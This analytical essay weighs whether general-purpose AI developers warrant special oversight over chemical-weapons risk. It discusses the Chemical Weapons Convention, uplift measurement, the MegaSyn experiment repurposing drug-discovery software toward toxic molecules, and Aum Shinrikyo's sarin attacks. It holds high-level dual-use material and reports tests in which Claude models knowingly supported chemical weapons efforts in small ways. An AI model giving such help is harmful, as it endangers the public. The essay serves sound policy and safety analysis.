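# Should developers of general-purpose AI face special oversight because their models might help design chemical weapons?

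## The argument and the terms it uses

Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions on many subjects, including chemistry, and some of that chemistry would be useful to someone who wanted to make a weapon. Some people argue that this doesn't justify placing the companies that train the models under oversight that other software makers don't face, since almost any general tool can be used to commit a crime. Others reply that a model differs from a textbook or a calculator because it can work through a problem with its user, and that duties in proportion to the danger are fair.

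### Models, weapons and dual use

A general-purpose AI model can do many unrelated tasks. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted in European Commission guidance, defines it as a model that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however its maker brings it to market. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping before a market release, according to the German regulator's page, Bundesnetzagentur's *General-purpose AI models*. Because generality is hard to measure, officials use computing power as a rough substitute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at 10^23 floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic) in training, for a model that can generate language or turn text into images or video. This threshold is only indicative, so a model above it may not count as general-purpose, and one below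 it may.

The dispute is about general-purpose models and their developers, not software built for one job, such as a synthesis-planning tool that only proposes ways to make a given molecule. A developer is the organisation that trains a model and decides how to release it. Some developers keep the model on their own servers and let users reach it through a website or a paid connection. Others publish an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

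The Chemical Weapons Convention defines "chemical weapon" to include more than gas shells. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers the treaty and publishes its text. Article II covers toxic chemicals and their precursors, the reactants used to make them. It also covers munitions and devices specifically designed to cause harm by releasing those chemicals, and equipment specifically designed for use directly with such munitions. A toxic chemical is any chemical whose action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals.

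That covers many ordinary industrial chemicals. Article II therefore exempts chemicals that the holder intends for a permitted purpose, as long as the types and quantities fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military uses that do not rely on toxicity as a method of warfare. Under this rule, called the general purpose criterion (the name is unrelated to general-purpose AI), the same chemical can be lawful industrial stock or a weapon, depending on its intended use. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that a chemical someone intends for a weapon is a chemical weapon whether or not it appears on the treaty's lists.

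Under the treaty's definition, a language model is not a chemical weapon, because it is neither a chemical nor a munition and nobody designed it specifically for use with one. The treaty matters to the dispute as a precedent, and both sides can cite it. Defenders of AI developers can point out that the definition depends on what the holder of the material intends. Their opponents can point to the condition about quantities and to the inspection of peaceful plants.

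Dual-use means useful for both peaceful and hostile ends. The OPCW applies the term to chemicals and equipment. The definition in European export law, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Updated EU regulation on dual-use enters into force*, also includes software and technology, and items that can help in the design of chemical weapons. Taken literally, that definition would cover even a spreadsheet, so export rules list particular items. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* noted in 2024 that both the European regulation and the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among some forty countries, leave out software that is "generally available to the public". It found no multilateral agreement at that time that advanced AI is dual-use. A US executive order then in force used the term for general-purpose models, while the EU's AI Act did not. The label does little to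 settle the dispute, because nearly everyone involved would accept that a capable model is dual-use in the plain sense and still disagree about what follows.

Most of the factual argument is about uplift and marginal risk. Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task when they have the model. If the chance is p₀ without the model and p₁ with it, uplift is p₁ − p₀. Marginal risk is the risk the model adds beyond what people could already do with search engines, books and other software. It grows with uplift, the number of people who try, and the harm each success causes. Relative figures can mislead, since a model that doubles a one-in-a-million chance adds only another one in a million.

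### A ladder of oversight

Special oversight means placing duties on AI developers beyond those the law places on every business. It can be light or strict, and people who disagree about "regulation" may have different levels in mind.

The lowest level of oversight is ordinary law alone. A developer is liable for fraud, negligence or knowingly helping a criminal, much as a hardware shop is. At the next level, the developer must also publish a safety plan. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has such a plan, which it describes as voluntary. The plan sets capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. These thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons production. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, such as refusals, monitoring and checks on who may use the model.

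The next level up is testing required by law, which the European Union already has. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating point operations poses "systemic risk", though its developer can rebut this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

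An outside audit adds a check, by someone the company does not control, on whether it did what it promised. The strictest form of oversight requires the developer to get a licence before release. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, argues for licensing by comparing AI with a chemical plant that explodes. Insurance, bonds and compensation funds can compensate the plant's victims, it argues, but nothing can compensate for a catastrophe to humanity, so permission has to come first. This reasoning applies only in part to chemical weapons, because the piece is about existential harm, and a chemical attack by a small group, though terrible, would fall well short of that.

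Stricter forms of oversight cost more and give officials more discretion, so evidence strong enough to justify requiring a published plan may be far too weak to justify requiring a licence. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, the Cato Institute objected in October 2026 that American developers had taken on more and more commitments while nobody had said which agency judges compliance, or at what point a company has failed.

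### The toolmaker argument

Set out in full, the argument against special oversight has five premises:

1. The dangerous ability is a by-product of ability that ordinary chemistry needs.
2. The model adds little to existing sources.
3. The maker of a general tool is not answerable for a criminal's use of it.
4. Governments do not oversee the makers of comparable tools on this ground.
5. Controls on chemicals and on users work better.

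The conclusion is that developers should not face special oversight because their models might help someone design a chemical weapon.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who heads the laboratory Answer.AI, stated the core of this argument clearly in April 2024, when he commented in a personal capacity on SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models. Howard (2024) wrote in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* that a model is a general piece of software, much like a word processor, a calculator or a web browser. Its creator "can not ensure that a model is never used to do something harmful", any more than the developer of a browser could. He argued that if the law makes creators liable anyway, only big companies with well-funded legal teams will be able to create such tools. He wanted lawmakers to regulate applications in high-risk fields such as healthcare,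 criminal justice and critical infrastructure, but not the development of models.

Howard's comment is about harmful use of every kind and never mentions chemical weapons. It mainly argues that the maker is innocent, that models are like other software, and that rules on use are better targeted. It doesn't estimate how much a model helps anyone do harm. This omission matters because the calculator comparison is persuasive partly due to an unstated belief that calculators contribute little to crime.

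It also does not follow from "cannot ensure" that developers "should not be liable", because no level of oversight discussed here requires a guarantee. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, the bill would have set up a state office to review developers' annual certifications and issue standards sufficient to prevent "unreasonable risks" from models with hazardous capabilities. A developer can meet a standard of reasonableness without preventing every misuse. Howard's better point is that a small team that cannot predict how a court will read "unreasonable" may decide out of fear not to publish its model.

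He did support some regulation. Two months later, in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, Howard (2024) recommended that lawmakers regulate AI systems, the finished products that people use, but not the models inside them. He added an update after the state's Privacy Committee told him that the bill's definitions were originally meant to do this.

### A narrow version and a broad one

The narrow version of the toolmaker argument holds that the mere possibility of misuse does not justify special oversight. A model could in principle produce a weapons plan, but so could a chemistry graduate with access to a library. Possibility alone is therefore no reason to single out AI developers. Someone who holds this view can accept new duties once somebody has measured real uplift. The broad version makes the much stronger claim that developers should face no special oversight even then.

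The broad and narrow versions rest on different premises. Defenders of the broad version concede for the sake of argument that models add more than a little, so they must rely on other claims: that developers are not to blame for their users' crimes, that comparable tools don't face special oversight, and that other controls work better. Howard's 2024 comment reads as the broad version, since nothing in it depends on how much a model helps. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a November 2026 essay by two writers who disclaim any expertise in AI, is closer to the narrow version. They argue that new risks usually resemble old ones and call for less sweeping measures than alarmed people suppose, but they accept that AI tools can do terrible damage in the wrong hands.

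The narrow version of the argument is hard to use against every level of oversight, because someone has to test a model for uplift before anyone can know whether it provides any. If developers test voluntarily and report honestly, ordinary law may be enough. Otherwise, a government that wants evidence before it acts has to require the tests, which is already a form of special oversight.

### The case for duties on developers

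People who favour oversight can accept that the dangerous ability is a by-product of useful chemistry. Many toxic chemicals are useful too, which is why the general purpose criterion exists. But they deny that a shared origin makes the two uses inseparable in practice, because a developer may be able to train a model to refuse a harmful request and still answer a similar harmless one. Chemistry is relevant to this premise, as are tests of whether safeguards can block harmful help without degrading ordinary help. It also matters how useful a design is to someone with no laboratory skill.

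The evidence so far suggests that models add modestly to what people can already do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the relevant information is already on the internet, but models let novices find it and put it in context faster than searching does, and can give real-time advice over video and audio. Some experts conclude that this makes chemical or biological weapons development "somewhat easier" than internet access alone. Only measuring uplift against a fair baseline can show how much easier. Much of the evidence people cite on this point measures something else. In February 2026, for example, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) covered tests in which two Claude models, in certain computer-use settings, knowingly supported efforts toward chemical weapons "in small ways". The tests show that the models were willing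 to help, but that help may be of little use.

Official warnings are firmer but offer less evidence. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *International Experts Convene In London To Tackle Evolving Chemical Weapons Threats*, a reprint of a British government release of October 2026, quotes a US defence official as saying that "super intelligent systems", automated chemistry, 3D printing and drones are together "rapidly lowering traditional barriers" to chemical weapons. She did not say how much of this was due to AI. The same month, *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted Anthropic's filing for a share offering as saying that its best models had shown capabilities that "could provide meaningful assistance" to makers of chemical, biological or other weapons. If the quotation is accurate, it is a striking admission, though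 companies have legal reasons to list every risk in such a filing, and the sentence groups several kinds of weapon together. The distinction between them matters because a separate Anthropic framework of developers' duties gives priority to biological weapons, cyber operations, loss of control and automated research, but not to chemical weapons.

The premise about answerability is a question of law and ethics, which measurement cannot settle. Supporters of oversight say that it confuses blame with precaution, because a developer can owe some precautions beforehand without sharing the blame for a poisoning. They add that a developer who runs a model on its own servers differs from a textbook author because it can watch for misuse and cut people off. The National (2026) reported in September on Anthropic's review of attempts to misuse Claude, including attempts to build weapons; the company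 said that it had disrupted every operation in the review. This is the company's own account, it cannot include attempts that nobody noticed, and the example in the news report is from biology. Still, a calculator maker could not have produced such a review, because it cannot see how its products are used. The developer of an open-weight model loses this control on release. That makes Howard's comparison fit better, but it also makes the decision to release more serious, so the two sides draw opposite conclusions from it.

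Whether governments leave makers of comparable tools alone depends on which tools count as comparable. AI developers look singled out when compared with makers of browsers and word processors, but lightly treated when compared with chemical plants or pathogen laboratories. Howard took a model's generality as an excuse, because nobody can foresee all the uses of a general tool, whereas the European Commission gives it as a reason for "particular responsibilities", because so many other products are built on top of the model. The relevant evidence is how other dual-use industries are overseen and why lawmakers chose that oversight.

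The remaining premise is that controls on chemicals and users work better. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* says such weapons could re-emerge through state programmes, terrorist or criminal groups, or lone individuals, and could be produced in a converted factory or even a home. Inspectors cannot visit every home, which is an argument for some earlier check. But a person working at home still needs chemicals, so a control on supply applies there as well as in factories, whatever software was used. The record of actual use also favours the toolmaker's side a little. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain's address to the OPCW's member states in November 2026, warns that AI could change the threat, but it names Russia as the gravest danger to the treaty,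 and a state with its own chemists has little need of help from AI. Evidence on where past plots failed and what each kind of control costs would help to test the premise. Even if controls on chemicals prove more effective, that counts against duties on developers only if the two are substitutes, and a government can have both.

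## The steps from a chemical design to a working weapon

Someone who wants a chemical weapon has to choose an agent (the toxic chemical), plan how to make it, obtain the materials, produce it, keep it usable and deliver it. At each step the obstacle may be a lack of information, hands-on skill, material or equipment. A model can supply information, but it can make up for missing skill only by giving advice. It can't supply material or equipment, though it may help someone use a laboratory that has both. How much a weapons plan helps therefore depends on how much of the difficulty was a lack of information.

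### Choosing an agent

Many chemicals are highly poisonous, but few make usable weapons. Zanders (1999) wrote in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* that military researchers investigated a huge number of toxic compounds, but armies used or stockpiled only about 70 in the twentieth century. Armies wanted a chemical that was deadly but that their own soldiers could handle. It also had to last in long storage without decaying or corroding its container, and then survive the air and the force of its release. No chemical was best on every count, so armies had to compromise.

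The obstacle at this step is information, and for the known agents much of it is old and public. Software can add predictions about chemicals that nobody has studied. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the work of fifteen specialists who spent 2025 studying what AI means for the chemical weapons treaty. They cite Luechtefeld and colleagues (2018), whose software averaged 87% balanced accuracy (the mean of its success rates on harmful and harmless chemicals) across nine toxicity tests. Repeats of the animal tests agreed only 81% of the time. The 87% figure doesn't carry over directly to weapons, because sorting chemicals into safety categories is easier than predicting how deadly a new compound would be to people. But the group concluded that models built to screen medicines for safety could, in principle, also help someone search for harmful chemicals.

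### The 2022 experiment

Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins published the best-known demonstration of this in 2022. Ekins runs Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that uses software to look for new drugs. A Swiss government laboratory had invited the company to speak at a conference about how such software might be misused. Ekins writes in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that the team had never considered such misuse before.

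The company's software, MegaSyn, generates new molecules and scores each one with other models that predict its effects in the body. It normally rewards a molecule for acting on the intended target and penalises it for predicted toxicity. For the experiment, the team made it reward toxicity instead and steered it toward compounds like a known nerve agent. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that scored within the range the team had set. They included many known chemical warfare agents, along with new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* adds that the software ran on a 2015 Mac and that the team had not given it the exact structure of the nerve agent.

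The team did not make or test any of these molecules. Their toxicity is a prediction, and nobody checked whether a chemist could produce the new ones or whether they would last in storage. Some may well have been practical, since the software had learned mostly from drug-like molecules that chemists can make, but that is a guess. The number 40,000 also depends on where the team set its threshold, and it is a better measure of how fast the software works than of how many weapons it found.

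Finding the known agents was a useful check that the software was searching in the right region, though the team had pointed it there. It would have helped an attacker very little, because the researchers recognised those agents by comparing them with structures in public databases. New molecules would matter more to a state that could make and test them. Zanders noted reports that Russia had developed agents that are not on the treaty's lists, so routine inspections might miss them. Such agents would still be illegal under the general purpose criterion.

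The experiment gives good support to the toolmaker's premise that dangerous ability is a by-product of useful ability. The company had earlier used MegaSyn to look for drugs that act on the same target in the body as the nerve agent, because such drugs can help treat conditions like Alzheimer's disease. Urbina told Scientific American that the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before". The team needed only a little programming to switch from one use to the other.

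The MegaSyn experiment is much weaker evidence about chatbots, because MegaSyn is a specialised model that only designs molecules. This is a problem for people who cite the experiment in favour of duties on the developers of general-purpose models. Rules that apply only above a large threshold of computing power would also almost certainly not have covered MegaSyn, which ran on a 2015 Mac.

Experts disagreed about what the result meant for policy. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, said past programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. She thought regulation could be premature until somebody showed that the technology could readily help people develop weapons. Elana Fertig, a quantitative scientist at Johns Hopkins University, answered that generating so many candidates so easily could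 still speed up the process. These views are compatible, because software can save a weapons programme months at the design step and still make no difference to a group that would have failed at a later one.

### Planning, materials and production

Chemists usually plan by retrosynthesis, working backwards from the molecule they want to simpler ones they can obtain. The number of possibilities grows very fast. *General purpose models for the chemical sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from Koziarski and colleagues in which a few hundred starting molecules allow tens of thousands of solutions with one type of reaction, and about 10^22 with five. Nobody could search that many by hand, so a synthesis-planning tool that has learned from records of past reactions can save a chemist a lot of time. The OPCW group found that these tools now help chemists find a route,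 choose reagents and improve reaction conditions, and that they lower the technical barrier to planning.

A plan that looks right on a screen may fail in a laboratory. Chemists rely heavily on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn through practice and can't easily put into words, such as how to anticipate a problem. Alampara and colleagues also describe "hidden variables", which are conditions that affect an experiment but that nobody records. Their example is seasonal changes in a laboratory's surroundings, which chemists mention only privately, if at all. A model that learns from published text can't learn what was never published. Every prediction in chemistry therefore needs an experiment to confirm it, and a person who can't do the experiment can't tell whether a plan is good.

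General-purpose models and synthesis-planning tools have different strengths. Alampara and colleagues expect general-purpose models to work better with the small, messy datasets common in chemistry, although in 2025 they described many of the applications as prototypes. Planning tools are already on the market. According to the OPCW group, some vendors do little or nothing to check who the user is, and anyone can install and run the open-source versions. If a government is worried about the planning step, imposing duties on chatbot makers would cover only part of it.

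Obtaining materials is a different problem because the obstacle is physical. The OPCW group lists access to precursors, specialised equipment and supply chains, along with tacit knowledge, among the barriers that have historically held people back. Software can't supply a chemical, and a supplier who refuses an order stops even a good plan. Software might still ease this step indirectly. Control lists contain only what someone thought to include, and the group warned that planning tools could reveal gaps in them. It wants the OPCW to look for those gaps first.

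Production takes both skill and equipment. A process that works in a small flask can fail or turn dangerous in a large vessel, and the people running it are the first at risk. Chemists learn to manage this by troubleshooting. A general-purpose model might help with that more than a textbook, since the user can describe what went wrong and ask again. But the model has only the user's description to go on, and a novice may leave out the detail that matters because they lack the skill to recognise it.

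### Storage and delivery

Even a highly toxic agent is useless as a weapon if it decays in its container or breaks down on release. Knowledge of how to prevent this is less widely available than knowledge of ordinary chemistry. Zanders points out that, especially after the Second World War, governments kept the last stages of their programmes, including making and testing munitions, in facilities they owned or controlled.

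Delivery requires working equipment and people who can operate it safely. Software can simulate how a chemical spreads, and the OPCW group recommends such simulations for training inspectors. But someone still has to build the device and test it without poisoning themselves or attracting attention.

Poisoners who targeted individuals have mostly avoided the difficulty of delivery. In most of the cases Zanders reviewed, such as poisons added to food, only the person who swallowed the chemical was harmed. These crimes can be lethal, and the chemical counts as a weapon under the treaty's definition, but they are far older than AI and need little design or planning. The argument about AI developers concerns mass attacks, for which delivery is much harder.

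### Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, is the best historical test of how hard these steps are, because it had almost everything a private group could want. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism*, a journal article, reports that the sect had about 50,000 members and more than $1 billion in assets. The sect recruited promising young scientists from Japan's leading institutes. Police later learned that it had acquired more than 100 tons of chemical ingredients and employed chemists in a sophisticated secret plant, where they made sarin and other nerve agents. Japan's Ministry of Justice says the sect "nearly completed" its sarin plant, and operated it, between November 1993 and late December 1994.

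The sect's attacks achieved much less than these resources might suggest. In March 1994 its members tried to kill the leader of a rival religious group, but the sprayer on their van malfunctioned and contaminated its operators. In June they used an improved sprayer in the town of Matsumoto against three judges who were about to rule on a land dispute. The sprayer worked, and according to Zanders the attack killed seven people and injured 600, but the attackers made several errors and the judges survived. In March 1995 members released sarin on the Tokyo underground. Thirteen people eventually died and more than 5,500 were injured.

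For the Tokyo attack, the sect went back to a cruder method. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* reports that the attackers left punctured bags of liquid sarin on busy trains, and that people have attributed the limited serious injuries to this unsophisticated dispersal. A month later, a bomb in Oklahoma City killed 168 people. The comparison matters for marginal risk because a group that only wants to kill many people has other methods, and a model that makes one difficult method slightly easier may not change what the group does.

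Zanders traces the failures to the way the sect worked. It relied on relatively unskilled members to run and maintain its installations, which led to accidents and leaks. It chose people for their devotion and kept secrets from its own staff. The same people developed the agents, designed the devices that released them and carried out the attacks, although they had no experience planning operations. He concludes that terrorists could certainly acquire chemical weapons but face "enormous obstacles", and that their agents would probably be well below military quality.

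Aum had trained chemists and did make sarin. Its history is often cited as proof that information was never the problem, but it supports that claim only for the chemistry. Poor training, bad maintenance and inexperienced planning are partly failures of know-how, and an adviser available at any hour might have helped with them. Secrecy cut the sect's staff off from expert advice. A chatbot can give some advice without involving another person, unless its developer monitors the service.

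Aum is also an unusual case. A small group with no chemists would gain more from a model at the planning step than Aum would have, but it would lack Aum's plant, billion dollars and hundred tons of ingredients. In general, the groups that would learn the most from a model tend to be the least able to use what they learn. The worrying exceptions are those in between, such as a small group with some training and access to a laboratory, and Aum's record provides little evidence about them.

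### How help at one step affects the whole

A simple calculation shows why help with planning can matter a lot or hardly at all. Let p₁ to p₆ be the chances of getting through each of the six steps, given success at the steps before it. The chance of ending with a working weapon is then the product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Suppose, for illustration, that a model raises a group's chance of making a sound plan from 50% to 90% and changes nothing else. The group's overall chance of producing a working weapon becomes 1.8 times what it was, so a chance of 1 in 1,000 rises to 1.8 in 1,000. If the group has no chance of obtaining the materials, its overall chance stays at zero however good the plan is.

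The same formula also supports the case for oversight. If a model makes success at each of the six steps 20% more likely, the overall chance rises by a factor of 1.2⁶, or about three, though no single step looks much easier. General-purpose models are more likely than specialised ones to help in this way, because one model can discuss chemistry, equipment and logistics. A test of chemical knowledge alone would miss most of this effect.

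Zanders's own account of how groups acquire weapons adds to the formula the choices a group makes at each obstacle. The group may put in the effort to overcome it, decline to, or reduce the effort needed by settling for something worse than it first wanted. A group that saves effort on planning can spend it on production, or it can discover sooner that production is beyond its abilities and give up. Better information may therefore make some groups more dangerous and discourage others.

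### Automated and remote laboratories

If the need for hands-on skill protects the public, machines that replace that skill are a more serious development than software that writes plans. The OPCW group examined two kinds. A cloud laboratory runs experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet and never touch the chemicals. RAND, an American research institute cited by the group, counted fifteen organisations that run such laboratories. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the next experiment based on the results of the last one, and robots carry it out. The group also says that AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with little guidance, can now coordinate several stages of design and testing. A general-purpose model could act as such an agent and connect a user's request to the specialised tools.

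The group found that tasks such as planning a synthesis route, choosing conditions and improving a process are moving from chemists to digital systems. It concluded that less reliance on tacit knowledge may challenge traditional ways of checking that countries obey the treaty. When a customer designs a molecule with software and a distant laboratory makes it, the customer buys no chemicals or equipment, so authorities who monitor purchases may see only part of the activity. This weakens the toolmaker's claim that controls on chemicals work better than controls on models, at least if the chemical controls cover only the customer.

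It doesn't follow that duties on AI developers are the remedy, because a cloud laboratory's operator buys the chemicals, keeps records of every job and can refuse a customer. A novice who uses one is hiring skill from a company that can ask questions. The group itself notes the growing importance of identity checks and logs at these facilities. A private self-driving laboratory would have no outside operator to screen its work, but it is expensive, and its owner would still have to obtain the materials.

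The group's evidence is also more limited than its warnings may suggest. It worked from published research and 26 presentations, and it reports no trial in which an unskilled person made a dangerous chemical with these systems. It bases its statement that automation may "deskill" complex tasks on a paper about AI and synthetic biology. It says that automated laboratories are still mostly in advanced research settings, and according to reviews it cites, their future is hard to predict and the security concerns are apparently manageable. These laboratories are also designed mainly for experiments, so a request to make and ship a large quantity of a toxic product would probably stand out. Storing and delivering the weapon would remain as difficult as before.

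### Why chemical agents differ from pathogens

Chemical weapons pose a different problem from biological weapons because a chemical agent does not reproduce. If an attacker makes a quantity Q, a fraction f of it reaches people, and a harmful dose is d, then the number of people harmed can't exceed Q × f ÷ d. To harm twice as many people, the attacker has to make twice as much or get twice the fraction to people. The fraction f is usually very small, so estimates of millions of deaths that come from dividing a stockpile by the lethal dose are a poor guide to real attacks.

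A pathogen can multiply before its release, and a contagious one can keep multiplying afterwards. If each infected person infects R others, the total number of cases after n rounds of infection is 1 + R + R² + … + Rⁿ. With R equal to 2, one case becomes 2,047 after ten rounds with no further action by the attacker. Real outbreaks slow as people become immune or change their behaviour, and some pathogens barely spread between people. Still, the harm from a chemical weapon always depends on the quantity the attacker made, unlike the harm in the worst biological case.

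Chemical weapons nevertheless seem easier for a group to produce than biological ones. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study of the sect led by former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, draws on interviews and letters with the sect's former leaders. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig as saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas with chemicals, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe". Aum's record fits this, since its sarin killed people but its biological program failed despite impressive resources and dedicated staff (Rosenau, 2001, *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*).

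Each side can use part of this contrast between chemistry and biology. If chemistry is closer to following a recipe, then information matters more in chemistry than in biology, and a model that supplies good recipes deserves more attention. Danzig's condition about training limits that argument, because following a recipe in a laboratory takes skill. The need for quantity supports the case against special oversight, because a large chemical attack requires large amounts of material, which suppliers and inspectors might notice, whereas a biological attack might begin with very little. Because the two fields differ, a government can't justify chemical rules by citing the danger of a pandemic, and evidence that a model helps with biology doesn't show that it helps with chemistry.

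### What "could produce a weapons plan" implies

The phrase "could produce a weapons plan" covers abilities ranging from naming a known agent to guiding someone through weeks of failed experiments. A model that can only name an agent adds almost nothing to what a library offers, while one that can guide the experiments would substitute for some of the skill that Aum's untrained workers lacked. Two people can therefore agree that a model "could produce a weapons plan" while having very different models in mind.

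Someone with a detailed plan for a chemical weapon may still be unable to carry it out. The plan may be wrong, which takes a laboratory to find out, and even a correct plan may be useless to someone without materials. But the plan could still be dangerous if it is all that someone with a laboratory and materials lacks. A fully trained chemist could probably have worked one out unaided, so the model matters most to people whose skill and access fall just short of what is needed.

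The toolmaker's premise about by-products is strong for some steps and weak for others. A developer can't easily remove the ability to plan a synthesis without harming ordinary chemistry, because the planning works the same way whatever the target chemical is. The premise is weaker for the step of releasing a toxic chemical among people. There is some overlap with legitimate work, since farmers spray chemicals and emergency planners model leaks, but few legitimate users need help with an attack itself. A developer could refuse such requests with little effect on anyone else, and without deciding whether every question about synthesis is suspicious.

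A model's ability to write a weapons plan is a reason to investigate it, but that ability alone is a poor reason to require a license for it. An investigator would have to find out how far real people get toward a working weapon with and without the model, and at which step they stop.

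## How much help AI models add, and how it is measured

Experiments can test the toolmaker's claim that a model adds little to what people can already find. Researchers have run several in biology but only one large-scale experiment in chemistry, which used written plans that nobody carried out.

### Marginal risk as a calculation

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a paper about open-weight models, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) gave the idea of marginal risk its present form in this debate. They noticed that researchers who disagreed about the danger were often answering different questions. One might show that a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and another might reply that the same information is on the internet. Both can be right without showing whether the model makes an attack more likely.

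Their framework asks anyone who claims a danger to go through six steps:

1. Name the threat, and who would carry it out with what resources.
2. Establish how much risk exists without the model.
3. List the defences that exist already.
4. Show what the model adds, given that risk and those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

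Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects ranging from email scams to biological weapons, and found six incomplete. None of the seven was about chemical weapons. They note that an incomplete study may still be sound, but it can't establish by itself that the models have raised the risk.

The framework carries over to chemistry, and to models that stay on a developer's servers, without much change. Its central quantity can be written as a formula:

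added expected harm = serious attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × harm per success

As an example with invented numbers, suppose 20 groups or individuals seriously attempt a chemical attack each decade, a model raises the share that succeed from 1% to 2%, and each successful attack kills 100 people. The model then adds 20 × (0.02 − 0.01) × 100 = 20 expected deaths a decade.

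Those 20 deaths are an average, and most decades would have no successful attack. With these inputs, the chance of a decade without one is about 82% if nobody has the model and 67% if everybody does. The model doubles the danger, but nobody could tell that from a single decade without a successful attack. This is a good reason to run experiments rather than wait for the historical record.

Past incidents can suggest a realistic success rate for chemical plots. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) uses figures from a database of incidents involving non-state groups (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Of 387 chemical plots in which the group apparently intended to release an agent, 214 led to its use, and 11 caused 100 or more casualties. If success means causing at least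 100 casualties, about 3% of the plots succeeded, presumably most of them without help from a chatbot. The count excludes vague early plots and plots that nobody discovered.

The formula holds the number of attempts fixed, but easy advice may lead more groups to try. If ten more do, expected deaths rise from 20 × 0.01 × 100 = 20 to 30 × 0.02 × 100 = 60, so the model adds 40 deaths instead of the 20 it would add if the number of attempts stayed the same. A trial can't detect this effect, because its participants try only because researchers asked them to. Trials measure the difference in success rates, so the number of attempts and the deaths per successful attack have to be estimated from other evidence.

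### The choice of baseline

How much help a model appears to add depends on what it is compared with, which could be a library, a search engine, the chatbots already on the market, or an open-weight model. A government that wants to know whether language models in general deserve special oversight should compare them with the internet. A developer deciding whether to release one more model will naturally compare it with its rivals' models, which usually gives a much smaller estimate of the help it adds.

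The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes the second kind of comparison, describing the language model's contribution to biological weapons capability as "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline". That may well be true, and it is a fair point for the model's developers to make, since withholding one model achieves little when an equivalent is free to download.

Increases in risk that are each too small to matter can add up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" scenario. If each of ten successive models raises the success rate by 10% over the previous one, every developer can truthfully report a small increase, yet the final rate is about 2.6 times the original (1.1¹⁰). The report proposes that companies or regulators first set a tolerable level of risk and then measure every increase against it. However, better defences could keep marginal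 risk low even as models improve.

Many developers don't choose a baseline at all. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), published in November, most current evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools.

### Question sets and comparisons with experts

The easiest test to run is a set of questions. Amazon and the developers of Beam both use WMDP-Chem, the chemistry part of a public benchmark of hazardous knowledge. It has 408 multiple-choice questions, according to *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026).

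A low score on such a test is reassuring, since a model that gets the chemistry wrong is unlikely to help anyone learn it. A high score is hard to interpret because the questions also cover general chemical knowledge, purification and analysis, which any good chemistry assistant needs. The score therefore partly measures the legitimate ability that the toolmaker says is inseparable from the dangerous one. Beam's developers write that the test measures relevant knowledge but does not directly test the ability to develop or use chemical weapons, and that higher accuracy alone does not demonstrate such an ability.

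A harder test compares models with specialists. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, released its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. The overview draws on two years of testing, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025). The report states that models first matched the institute's PhD-level experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024, and exceeded the experts' level by up to 60% by the time of publication. The institute also found that models could write experimental protocols accurate enough to work in a real laboratory.

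These results are more impressive than multiple-choice scores, but most of them combine biology and chemistry. Of the three protocol-writing tasks that the AI Security Institute charts against experts, two come from microbiology and one from chemistry. The results also compare the model with an expert, which doesn't measure uplift. Someone without access to an expert might gain a lot from a program that answers like one, but they would still have to ask the right questions and notice wrong answers.

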